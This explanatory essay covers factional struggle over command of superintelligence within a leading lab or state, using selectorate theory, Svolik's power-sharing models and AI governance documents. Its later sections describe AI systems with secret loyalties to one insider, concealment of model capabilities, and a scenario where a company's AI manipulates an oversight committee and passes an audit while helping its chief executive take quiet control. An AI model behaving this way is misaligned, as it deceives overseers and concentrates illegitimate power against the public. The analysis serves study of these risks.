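# Factional conflict over who commands superintelligence within a winning lab or state

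## What there is to command, and who could claim it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research, strategy and weapons design. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. Much of the writing on its dangers is about whether such a system would obey people at all. A smaller body of work assumes that it would, and is about which people it would obey. Factional conflict over command is one part of that problem, because people inside the laboratory or state that first develops superintelligence may disagree about what it should do, and several of them may have some means of getting their way.

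How much it matters who commands superintelligence depends on how far its builders are ahead of their rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note from a research organisation, explains how a lead could become decisive. The builders of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system roughly as capable as people in all areas) must decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then takes over AI research, superintelligence could follow quickly. The project might then be able to build an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop competitors from catching up. Forethought calls this speculative. Nobody knows how fast or how concentrated the progress would be, and a slow or widely shared advance would leave no single group able to rule.

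The winning group is the laboratory or state that reaches decisive AI first, together with everyone who shares control of that AI. This includes a cloud company whose data centres run the model, but not a customer who pays for answers. A faction is a part of the winning group that acts together to gain or keep control of the AI against other parts. Command is the practical ability to decide what the AI does, regardless of the formal rules. It is narrower than power. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance.

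Entrenchment is the point after which no one inside or outside the winning group can remove those in command. Stead and Hobbs use the word more broadly, to mean an order that disempowers most people and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Insiders deserve separate attention because a group may be safe from outsiders well before any of its members is safe from the others.

### Why a laboratory or a state is not one agent

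When newspapers write that "the lab" or "Washington" has decided something, they leave out the negotiation behind the decision. As Stead and Hobbs point out, heads of state have historically had to rely on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and company leaders on boards and senior executives.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is a useful example because it had to publish its governance arrangements before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reported that seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, enough to outvote everyone else. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of TechCrunch's reporting, says the founders control those votes only while a majority of them agree. Otherwise, the special share votes in the same proportions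 as the ordinary shareholders, so a split among the founders would give outsiders the deciding votes. An independent trust also has the right to elect and dismiss most of the directors.

Putting every laboratory under one government project would move the conflict over who commands superintelligence inside that project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a design for such a project, includes internal power grabs among the threats to guard against.

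### The parts of command

The AI itself is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and whoever has the file and enough computing power can run the system. The laboratory's engineers and security staff usually look after the weights. Under the executives' direction, they also control who may use which version and with which safeguards switched on. This control will probably matter more as systems improve. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will deploy the most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them. A small part of the staff could then work for a while with the strongest model in the world while directors and ministers use an older one.

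A laboratory writes a model specification to state how its AI should behave and whose instructions prevail, and trains the AI to follow it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for cases where instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), since a revision in October 2026 OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. This ranking treats OpenAI as a single source of instructions, so it doesn't settle whose instructions prevail when people within OpenAI disagree.

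Anthropic's equivalent goes further. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the verdicts of Anthropic's legitimate decision-making processes "get the final say" on safety. Insiders who try to bypass those processes lose their claim to the model's cooperation, just as thieves of the weights would. Before any factional fight begins, a specification of this kind already favours whoever controls the official process, but the passage names no person or body. The document also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that talk of the model's character obscures the real power of the corporation that builds, configures and sells access to it. This objection is strong as long as the corporation can rewrite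 the document and retrain the model.

Most computing power lies outside the laboratories. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, by Stead and Hobbs's figures, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. A laboratory that owns its model's weights but rents its data centres could be unable to run the model at scale if the data centres' owner cuts it off.

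Legal office is the right to give orders that courts, banks and employees recognise. In a company it belongs to the chief executive and the board, and in a state to the president or prime minister and those they appoint. Small details can shift it. Before Anthropic went public, the trust was entitled to elect four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that one of those four seats was vacant in October 2026 and that the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. The vacancy meant that the trust's directors could tie with the other three but not outvote them.

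Money comes from investors, lenders and customers, and in this industry they are often the same firms that supply the machines. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, also bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google bought about $10 billion worth, and the further financing Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

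A government starts with far more armed force than any company. Forethought expects that a government can take control of a company, or threaten to, if it sees the company becoming extremely powerful.

In a hypothetical case, these parts are held by different people. The chief executive of the laboratory with the world's most capable AI orders engineers to deploy it to manage the power grids of a dozen friendly countries. The board forbids the deployment, and the defence ministry then demands immediate and exclusive use of the system. Nobody has full command until someone gives way. The chief executive has the access rights and engineers who are used to following orders. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but no director knows how to stop a deployment. The ministry can surround the data centre, which belongs to a cloud company, but has nobody who can operate the system. If the AI's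 specification resembles Anthropic's, the AI should refuse the chief executive once the board has voted, provided somebody can prove to it that the vote took place. Whether it should then work for the ministry depends on whether the demand is lawful, which a court may take months to decide.

### The contenders and their leverage

Each contender has aims of its own and something that the others would miss.

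| Contender | What it wants | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | A free hand to run the project and keep its lead; their own posts | Direction of the staff, access to the strongest models, knowledge of what those models can do |
| Boards | Executives who keep to the company's purpose and answer to the directors | The chief executive's appointment, approval of share issues and large contracts |
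| Safety staff | Testing and limits before deployment; a say in what the AI learns to value | Their labour, their approval of a release, their silence |
| Investors | A return, and often continued sales of chips or cloud services to the laboratory | Capital, credit and sometimes the machines themselves |
| Civilian agencies | Lawful control, security against foreign theft, public benefits | Permits, contracts, legal protection |
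| The military | Early or exclusive use, and denial of the system to enemies | Armed protection, large orders, its refusal to act against a rival claimant |

Staff have so far used their leverage only occasionally, most visibly in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that AI builders could organise and press for much more, such as a representative on the board or a voice in how their company evaluates its models. Anthropic's employees already have a narrow formal role. 凤凰网 reports that if a board committee rejects the trust's choice for one particular seat, the decision can go to an employee vote. Staff leverage may not last, because it depends on the company being unable to do the work without them, and AI is taking over a growing share of AI research.

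Investors have more power than their votes give them. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little say over who sits on the board. But the company will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking them for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A company in that position has to care what its investors think, at least until its AI earns enough to pay for itself.

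Civilian and military officials work for the same government but may disagree about who should hold the system. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a proposal for a national programme, calls for mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that "no single person or group" can wield the technology unchecked. The US nuclear chain of command is an odd model for that purpose, because it exists to carry out the decision of one person, the president, who needs nobody's consent to order a launch.

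Committee seats are also not a very good measure of a contender's strength. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. A company called Apex gets only three of the nine seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, executives from Apex and an allied firm are steering every major decision. The mechanism is common in real committees, where the people who prepare the options have influence that the voting rules do not reflect.

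### An AI that obeys somebody

The dispute presupposes that the AI obeys some human, which could turn out to be wrong. A superintelligence might pursue aims that nobody gave it, in which case no faction could command it. It might also refuse orders on principle. Askell and colleagues note that people who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and citizens to go along, and they want Claude to count itself among these "many hands" and to refuse such help, even to Anthropic. If training made that refusal reliable, several routes to sole rule would close. But a faction that controls training could try to remove the refusal, so the dispute would shift to who controls training.

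Given obedience, there are three main answers to whether the winners can stay united until their rule is permanent.

A winning lab or state can split because no leader rules alone, and those whose help a leader needs can take it to a rival. Political scientists call the smallest set of supporters a leader must keep the "winning coalition", and everyone who could join it the "selectorate". Supporters who expect to be cast aside after victory have a reason to move first, while they still hold something the leader needs.

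Another possibility is that one person takes power from all the others. Whoever has the best access to the AI uses it to replace colleagues, then guards, then officials, and each replacement makes the next one easier. The process may end in an AI-enabled coup, or it may end without any visible final step.

The remaining possibility is that the members share power durably. They divide the parts of command so that nobody can use the AI alone, or they avoid expelling anyone because each sees that a group that expels one member can expel the next. Sharing power this way requires that every member can detect cheating and still act against it.

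The choice between these answers depends on four disagreements. The deepest is about whether leaders will still need supporters. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours argues that AI workforces could make projects of that size possible without large human teams who have to be persuaded to take part. It is an open question how soon AI could replace such teams, not only in research but also in guarding buildings and repairing data centres.

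People also disagree about whether written rules bind. Forethought warns that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once the company has AGI. But a rule trained into the AI might hold when a written rule would not, because the AI itself would refuse the forbidden order.

The government could also claim command of a private project. Forethought expects that it would intervene, though probably in haste. To take control, it would have to act before the company's advantage exceeded its own, and officials would have to understand what they had taken over.

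The last disagreement is over how long entrenchment takes. Even people who detest each other might stay allied for a few months, but an alliance that has to last a decade must survive elections, illnesses, resignations and many changes of mind.

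## The case that the winners will split: leaders depend on supporters who can defect

The case that the winners of an AI race will split starts with the fact that leaders need helpers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's control over their institutions, notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services.

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow worked out what a leader must give such people to keep them loyal. Their selectorate theory, best known from their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is mainly about national governments, although they think it applies to companies too. It explains what leaders do by the size of two groups, with almost no role for personality or ideology.

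### What loyalty costs

A leader must keep the support of a winning coalition (W), which is part of a larger selectorate (S). In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W its central committee. In a junta, S might be the officer corps and W a critical group of generals and colonels. Leaders want above all to stay in office, and after that to keep as much of the budget as they can for their own purposes.

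Leaders can buy support with private goods, which go only to members of the winning coalition, or with public goods, which everybody enjoys. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, give the example of a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person. A leader who needs ten supporters can offer them $100 each, and they will prefer the money. If the leader needs a hundred supporters, each can get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. In an AI project, the private goods might be shares, high office or access to the strongest model. A cure for a common disease or protection from an AI disaster would be a public good.

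*Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the theory to a short game. A leader with a budget R proposes how to spend it. A challenger then makes a rival proposal for the same budget, and each member of the selectorate backs whoever offers more. The leader falls if even one member of the winning coalition leaves. If the leader survives, the existing supporters keep their places. If the challenger wins, nobody knows beforehand who will get the W places in the new coalition. The challenger can promise a place to anyone but cannot make the promise binding. Each of the S members of the selectorate therefore has the same chance of a place, W/S.

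The private-goods case is the one in which public goods cost too much to be worth buying. The challenger offers the whole budget, which comes to R/W for each member of the new coalition. A supporter who is thinking of defecting has to multiply this by the chance of getting in:

(W/S) × (R/W) = R/S

W cancels out, so the challenger's offer is worth R/S to each person, regardless of the number of places. The leader can guarantee current supporters their places, so each of them need only be paid R/S or slightly more. The total is (W/S) × R, and the leader keeps the rest.

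In the theory, the loyalty norm keeps a leader's supporters in place. They stay because a successor would probably leave them out of the new coalition, and this becomes more likely as W shrinks relative to S. Leaders therefore do best with few necessary supporters and many possible ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark that a leader's favourite system is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, because almost anyone could be brought into the coalition but hardly anyone has to be. The supporters would rather have a monarchy or a junta. They also like a small coalition, which gives each of them a larger share, but they want few outsiders who could replace them.

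### A secret project and a party state

Suppose a leader has a budget of 100 in each of three cases. In the first, the leader runs a secret AI project and needs ten supporters, who might include the engineers who can run the model, the officials who control access to the weights and the commander of the guards. Only two other people have the skills and clearance to replace any of them, so W, the number of supporters needed, is 10 and S, the number of people eligible, is 12. In the second, the leader runs a party state and also needs ten supporters, but can choose them from 1,000 people. The third is the secret project after AI has taken over the work of seven of the ten supporters. W is then 3, and S is still 12 if those seven remain eligible.

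| Case | W | S | Leader spends | Leader keeps | Each supporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret project | 10 | 12 | 83 | 17 | 8.3 |
| Party state | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Secret project, partly automated | 3 | 12 | 25 | 75 | 8.3 |

The leader of the secret project has to spend 83 times as much as the leader of the party state on the same number of people. Secrecy keeps out potential replacements as well as spies and rivals. The ten insiders know that a new leader would have to take most of them back, so the loyalty norm is weak. Their support is also fragile because the leader has only 17 left over. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that leaders get through crises by spending such a surplus on their supporters, and this leader has little to spend.

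Automation makes the leader richer, but each of the three remaining supporters still costs 8.3, because that price depends on the budget and the size of the selectorate, not on how many supporters the leader needs. The price could even rise if the seven displaced people lose their clearance and leave the selectorate. S would then fall to 5, and the three remaining supporters would cost 20 each, or 60 in total.

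A leader who understood this would try to make S larger, for instance by training deputies and writing down what the specialists know. AI could help without replacing anyone. If an AI assistant let any competent official do a specialist's job, S might rise from 12 to 1,000 while W stayed at 10, and the secret project would become as easy to hold together as the party state. So AI could threaten insiders well before it can do their jobs unaided.

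The party state's low cost also depends on the challenger having only private goods to offer. Suppose that a public good worth 1 to every person costs 50. The challenger can promise it to all 1,000 members of the selectorate, who will enjoy it whether or not they get a place in the coalition. The leader has only ten people to please and would rather match the offer with private payments than provide the good, but those payments now come to 1.05 each, and the total rises from 1 to 10.5. In an AI project, a credible plan to make the system safe could work in this way. A supporter who wanted it would have less reason to worry about getting a place in the next coalition. The simplified model assumes that the challenger will deliver the public good, but a real supporter might doubt that.

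### When one defection is enough

The figure of 83 depends on the rule that a single defection brings the leader down. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) uses the same rule in a fuller version of the model. Under the 2002 paper's more demanding rule, the challenger must both reduce the leader's coalition below W and assemble W supporters.

This makes a large difference when W is more than half of S. In the secret project, a challenger would need ten of the twelve people, so a leader who keeps three of them leaves the challenger one short. The leader can then give 8.3 each to three people instead of ten, for a total of 25 instead of 83. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this a blocking equilibrium and believe that such systems are rare among states. They may be more common among small technical projects, where nearly everyone is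 necessary.

The more realistic rule depends on what the defector can do. A commander whose guards change sides could end a leader's command in an afternoon. An engineer who resigns only takes away some labour, and a challenger who recruits that engineer still needs the other nine. But if the project needs ten people, a leader with three cannot run it either. Blocking then keeps the leader in office and leaves the AI idle, much as in the hypothetical dispute between a chief executive, a board and a defence ministry. A split in a closed project could easily end in this deadlock, which would endanger everyone in the project if a rival laboratory were only a few months behind.

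### Supporters who look ahead

The short game has one round. In the version by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, the rounds go on indefinitely, and the challenger can pay a defector a full share in the first round. Only afterwards does the defector face the W/S chance of keeping a place. How much this matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight people put on the next round compared with the present one. If there are only private goods and people value them in proportion to their amount, the leader's cost per round works out as:

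R × (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

With δ at 0.9, keeping supporters loyal costs 40 per round in the secret project, 10 in the party state and 13 in the partly automated project. The secret project is still the most expensive, but by a smaller margin. The cost per supporter is slightly higher in the partly automated project (4.3) than in the secret project (4.0). With less patient supporters (δ at 0.5), the gap is wider, at 19 compared with 8.6. Each supporter costs more in the partly automated project because a challenger with three places to fill can immediately offer a defector a third of the budget, while one with ten places can offer only a tenth.

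Leaders can pay patient supporters less, because patient supporters care more about future places in the coalition, which only the present leader can guarantee. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "patience is not a virtue", at least for the governed. If supporters give the future no weight, the leader must spend the whole budget on them, whatever the sizes of W and S. A winning AI project may be closer to this extreme than an ordinary dictatorship is, because someone who expects to be redundant in two years has little reason to value a guaranteed place in year three, however patient they are.

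The guarantee is doubtful because dictators do purge their inner circles, although the original model assumes that they don't. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) drops that assumption and considers supporters who are as unsure of their future under the leader as under the challenger. These supporters discount both offers equally, so the leader has to match everything the challenger could spend and has no surplus left. The effect is largest in small coalitions. Zeilberger regards equal uncertainty as an extreme case, since a leader's time in office always reveals something about whom that leader keeps. But if a leader has just given seven colleagues' jobs to an AI, that will probably not reassure the other three.

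Supporters may nevertheless allow a purge. Zeilberger points out that those who survive one can gain from the insecurity, because the leader must now reward them more, so they may even stir up trouble in their own ranks. Doing so is risky. In Ethiopia in the 1970s, factional struggles in the ruling council, the Derg, sent many of the losers to prison or execution, and by the end of the decade nearly all of its chief founders were among the casualties.

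Loyalty also depends on whether supporters expect the leader to last. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) gives the example of Robert Mugabe, who ruined Zimbabwe's economy and still kept the army and the elite loyal for most of his 37 years in power. They turned on him when his health was failing and they feared his wife would succeed him. The head of an AI project might lose support in the same way after a diagnosis, an indictment or a rumour that the government was about to take over the project.

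The same paper also gives a reason to expect fewer open splits. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each leader's risk of a coup or a revolution from the leader's health and time in office, the state of the economy and the country's institutions, then compared these risks with later changes in the size of the winning coalition. Leaders at high risk of revolution tended to widen their coalitions, and leaders at high risk of a coup tended to shrink them, usually by purging members. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did. A leader who sees a split coming acts first, so many splits never happen. In an AI project, outsiders might notice only that several senior people had left. Milan Svolik's model of dictatorship describes where a series of such expulsions can lead.

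### The dispute over the evidence

*The Logic of Political Survival* tested the theory on many outcomes, from government spending to life expectancy, and coalition size seemed to explain nearly all of them. Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that much of this success came from a statistical mistake.

The book's measure of coalition size, W, came from existing democracy scores and had a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy itself. To show that coalition size mattered in its own right, the book had to hold democracy constant. It first used W and S to predict the democracy score, then included in its regressions only the residual, the part of the score that the prediction missed. This procedure attributes to coalition size everything it has in common with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that it gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy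 out.

Clarke and Stone then reran the tests from the book's two main empirical chapters with the actual control variables. For government spending as a share of the economy, the estimated effect of W changed from +2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions were now associated with lower spending, the opposite of the prediction. Of the 70 coefficients they checked, 28 lost statistical significance and another five were significant with the wrong sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest, which Clarke and Stone found was more than four times too high. When they used a different measure of W/S that they considered more appropriate, two results supported the theory, ten contradicted it and 17 were not significant.

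The coefficient on S, the size of the selectorate, in their spending regressions bears directly on the comparison between the secret project and the party state. If a larger selectorate makes loyalty cheaper, spending should fall as S rises. Instead, the coefficient was positive in the book's own version and became more positive after the correction. This result doesn't support the loyalty norm, but it is only weak evidence against it, because the measure of S had just three possible values and public spending is a poor guide to what a dictator pays a dozen cronies.

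Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, conceded the statistical point but defended the theory in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They ran new tests without residuals and with controls for other elements of democracy. Coalition size was significant and had the predicted sign for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013). They argued that the available measures of coalition size overlap so much with political rights and political competition that it is very difficult to say which is responsible for a correlation.

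The original W could take only five values. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) replaced it with a continuous score, using data from V-Dem, a project that surveys country experts about political institutions. The score averages four things: the independence of the body that runs elections, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers to taking part in party politics, and whether succession is closed to anyone outside a family, an army or a single party. It generally did better than eight standard measures of regime type when compared on 30 measures of government policy. The same was true among non-democracies alone, which makes it harder to argue that the score only measures democracy.

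Even so, the new score measures how open a country's institutions are, not how many supporters its leader depends on. V-Dem acknowledges that earlier studies of support coalitions relied mainly on such proxies, and reports that Knutsen and colleagues (2025) have collected more direct data, including the size of the groups behind each regime. These groups are still parts of whole societies. None of the tests observed a group like a dozen people in a secure building, so the prediction that a secret AI project will be expensive to hold together has little statistical support of its own and depends on the assumptions behind it.

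### Where an AI project departs from the model

The challenger's inability to promise anyone a place rests on the assumption that nobody knows whom the challenger likes until after the takeover. In a small project where twelve people have worked together for years, most could make a good guess. A supporter who is certain of being kept would value the challenger's offer at R/W, or 10, instead of 8.3. So would a company that owns the data centres, since any new leader would need it. The loyalty norm in a closed project may therefore be even weaker than the formula implies, at least for the challenger's friends, though the challenger's known enemies would stay with the leader for very little.

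The model also assumes that everyone wants the same things. Gallagher and Hanson object that this makes it irrelevant who is in the coalition, when membership often matters at least as much as size. Their evidence comes from East Asia, where narrow ruling groups in countries such as South Korea, China and Vietnam produced the fast growth that the theory expects from broad coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for friendship and shared ideology, but assume their effects are small enough that rewards still decide the outcome.

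This is a serious omission for an AI laboratory, where some staff took the job because they were worried about the technology. A safety researcher who believes that a deployment could kill millions of people will not stay for 8.3, or perhaps for any sum. Another may trust the leader's intentions and stay for nothing. Principles can break up a coalition or hold it together regardless of the money on offer, so their overall effect on the chance of a split is hard to guess. They do make it harder for the leader to plan, because there is no longer a standard price for support.

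A more basic difference is that the prize might be permanent. In the model, the leader has to reward supporters in every round because they can leave in every round. Entrenchment would end this, because supporters who have helped a leader to irreversible power have nothing left to bargain with. Any promise of a lasting share would then depend on the leader's character or whatever mechanism enforces it. Supporters who see this coming should demand their share in advance, in a form the leader cannot take back, such as partial control over the AI. If they don't get it, they should leave while their departure can still hurt the leader. But a permanent prize also makes it more dangerous to back the losing side, with no second chance, and frightened people may prefer to stay close to the likely winner. The theory doesn't establish which motive is stronger. Much depends on whether the insiders can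 build a coalition that enforces its own bargain, as those who expect them to share power hope.

Finally, the model does not cover a leader who needs no supporters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators would no longer depend on a coalition if AI that followed their commands performed the key functions of the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) similarly argues that military and political leaders could seize power without needing to win people over, by replacing their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them.

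In the formula, this means reducing W to zero. With δ at 0.9, the leader pays each of the secret project's original ten supporters 4.0 per round. As AI replaces them, pay per supporter falls to 3.0 when seven are left, then rises to 10.8 for the last one, who gets nothing once replaced. The last few supporters therefore earn more and more until the leader no longer needs them, so they can't tell from their pay that they are about to be replaced. The best time for the ten to act together is at the beginning, while the leader still needs all of them. To recognize that time, they would have to know how much of one another's work the AI can already do, and the leader has good reason to hide that from them.

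## The case that one person will absorb the rest

The supporters in the secret project could stop their leader if they acted together early enough, but they may not be able to tell whether it is already too late. Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) describes a similar predicament. A dictator shares power with a ruling coalition but can use the top position to take more of it at the coalition's expense. No court will enforce their original bargain, so the coalition can only threaten a coup, which may get its members killed.

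According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, a review of such theories by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), this is dangerous for the coalition when the allies can't fully see what the dictator is doing and nobody can make a binding promise. Allies who saw everything could punish the first grab for power, and a dictator whose promises were binding would not make one.

### How small grabs add up

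Suppose the leader of a regime holds 35% of the power and the allies together hold 65%. Each time the leader grabs power, another 10 points move from the allies to the leader. The probability that a revolt succeeds equals the allies' share. If it succeeds, the allies get all 100 points. If it fails, they lose everything and go to prison, which they dislike as much as losing another 20 points. These numbers are illustrative, and Svolik's own model is more elaborate.

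At the start, a revolt is worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 20 = 58 points to the allies. If they let a grab pass, they keep only 55, so they should revolt if they are certain that one is under way. If they have only noticed a routine reorganisation, they still have 65 points, and revolting would leave them worse off. They should therefore revolt only if they are more than 70% sure that the leader has cheated.

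| Earlier grabs | Allies' share | Value of a revolt | What they keep if they let another grab pass | How sure they must be to revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 58 | 55 | 70% |
| One | 55 | 46 | 45 | 90% |
| Two | 45 | 34 | 35 | They never revolt |

The regime begins as what Svolik calls a contested autocracy, in which the allies can still remove the leader. After two unpunished power grabs, it becomes an established autocracy, in which they no longer can. The leader then no longer needs secrecy and can take the remaining power openly, as long as each step is small.

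The allies in the example are short-sighted because they weigh only the next power grab. Allies who thought further ahead would fight over smaller losses, but they would still have to tell a power grab from ordinary business, which could be hard in an AI company. The chief executive might take over approvals for the strongest model during a security scare, or move a stubborn deputy to another team. Each step has an innocent explanation, and that explanation may be true.

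Luck also affects whether power grabs are noticed. If each grab has an even chance of leaving convincing evidence, two in a row will go unnoticed one time in four. If the chance of evidence is one in five, they will go unnoticed 64% of the time. A leader who can work through AI instead of people has fewer witnesses. Stalin accumulated power this way without AI. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik 2012) opens with his beginnings as an obscure associate of more famous revolutionaries.

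Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, since insiders usually notice when a colleague disappears. Leaders may also purge rivals who could be dangerous later while those rivals are temporarily too weak to retaliate. Rivals in an AI project would have such periods of weakness, for instance just after a new model has taken over their department's work.

Regular meetings and reports help allies who can't see what the leader is doing, but not allies who are too weak to resist. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that parties and legislatures make it easier for dictators to share power, but only while their allies can credibly threaten to rebel. In the example, a committee that inspected the leader's decisions might raise the allies' certainty from 60% to 95%, which would be enough in the first two rows of the table but wouldn't help in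 the third.

### Why powerful colleagues may stand by

Unlike the allies in the example, real allies decide separately, and each may prefer that somebody else take the risk. If someone stops the leader, everyone in the inner circle is safer, including those who did nothing, but someone who tries and fails may suffer the consequences alone. The temptation to wait grows with the number of people who are strong enough to act, so a large circle of powerful colleagues could be easier to subdue than a small one.

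Suppose that some members could each stop the leader alone, but would lose half as much by acting as they would gain from the leader being stopped. If only one member is strong enough, that member will always act. If there are two, who reason alike and cannot consult each other, each will act half the time, so nobody acts in 25% of cases. If there are ten, each will act only about 7% of the time, and nobody acts in 46% of cases.

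The secret project fits this closely. Any of its ten indispensable people could halt it by refusing to work, so each can hope that someone else will refuse. The same could happen between institutions: the board may expect the government to step in, while officials expect the engineers to refuse and the engineers expect the board to dismiss the executive.

Coup attempts in autocracies since 1946 are consistent with the argument. Officers are less likely to try to replace the leader where the ruling party is strong, and party officials are less likely to try where the army is strong. Party officials become more willing when the army relies heavily on armoured vehicles, which give soldiers more to lose in a coup. But distrust could explain much of this too, because members of one faction may fear that another would side with the leader. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*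 that a regime's elite can lose its influence if it lacks cohesion, even when the dictator shares a good deal of power. An AI project that brings together founders, generals and cloud companies would probably suffer from both distrust and a lack of cohesion.

A leader can also exploit silence. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson recounts a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The plotters gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Each officer thinks the others may be in on it, so nobody objects, and the plotters end up with more or less the agreement they claimed.

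### Subordinates who are both able and loyal

Everything so far could happen in a dictatorship without computers, where the leader still depends on soldiers, officials and engineers who may refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three risk factors that could remove this dependence. The paper is mostly about seizing whole countries, but all three factors would also help one insider against the others.

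One way a single leader could take control is through an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning that it obeys only that leader. Dictators have traditionally had to choose between ability and loyalty. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, explain that competent subordinates are more likely to betray a dictator, which is one reason dictators often end up surrounded by loyal incompetents. AI could be both competent and loyal. *AI-Enabled Coups* imagines a laboratory that replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well, but management argues that this would slow the work and overrules them. Even if nobody is plotting anything, the executive ends up with a staff that won't object, and the directors lose the people who might have warned them.

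Another risk factor is secret loyalty, where an AI appears to serve the whole organisation but works for one person in it. Directors, ministers and generals could all use the same system and each believe they shared command. They would still hold real votes, but an AI loyal to one person would prepare the options and carry out the decisions. It might also pass its loyalty on to the next system it helped to build, so colleagues who missed the loyalty at first could find it much harder to undo later.

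The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. An executive or a head of state could demand it on grounds of security or productivity. Today a laboratory's researchers need its best models to do their jobs, which keeps access fairly wide. If AI does the research, that reason disappears. The few people who still have access could also conceal how capable the newest system is. Their colleagues would then miss the power grabs and misjudge how much power they had already lost. A director might think the allies are in the first row of the table when they are really in the third.

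Even the leader's closest allies would eventually be replaceable, as in the secret project. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the danger is considerably greater if a single project is far ahead.

### A chief executive and an oversight committee

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described in detail how an executive might do this. Its October 2025 scenario by Alex Kastner, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, follows the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain. At each stage the executive needs different people, and usually fewer of them.

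In the summer of 2027, the executive fears that the government is about to nationalise OpenBrain or regulate it out of existence. Making the company's AI secretly loyal to the executive would once have taken a team of engineers. The executive lacks the skills to do it and is afraid to ask the engineers, but AI now does most of the company's research and can do this too. The executive still needs favours from a few compliant employees, who don't know what the favours are for.

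The president then sets up an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, which votes on the company's main decisions. The executive has a seat on it but loses all special access to the AI. When some of the other members think about seizing more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the dangers. The executive doesn't need a majority on the committee as long as the other members keep taking the AI's advice.

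At this point the executive still needs the government. OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, and their presence limits what its AI can do without being detected. The committee and the AI both lobby for a single national project. The president agrees, and uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to transfer the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. The heads of the rival companies suspect the truth and demand an audit, which finds nothing. When they keep complaining, officials attribute it to envy.

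A politician with close ties to the executive wins the 2028 election and appoints the executive as a special adviser. Over time, people loyal to the executive replace the president's other advisers. Kastner compares the result to Japan under a shogun, with the president as a powerless emperor. The executive could stage a coup by now but has no reason to, since the president is no longer an obstacle.

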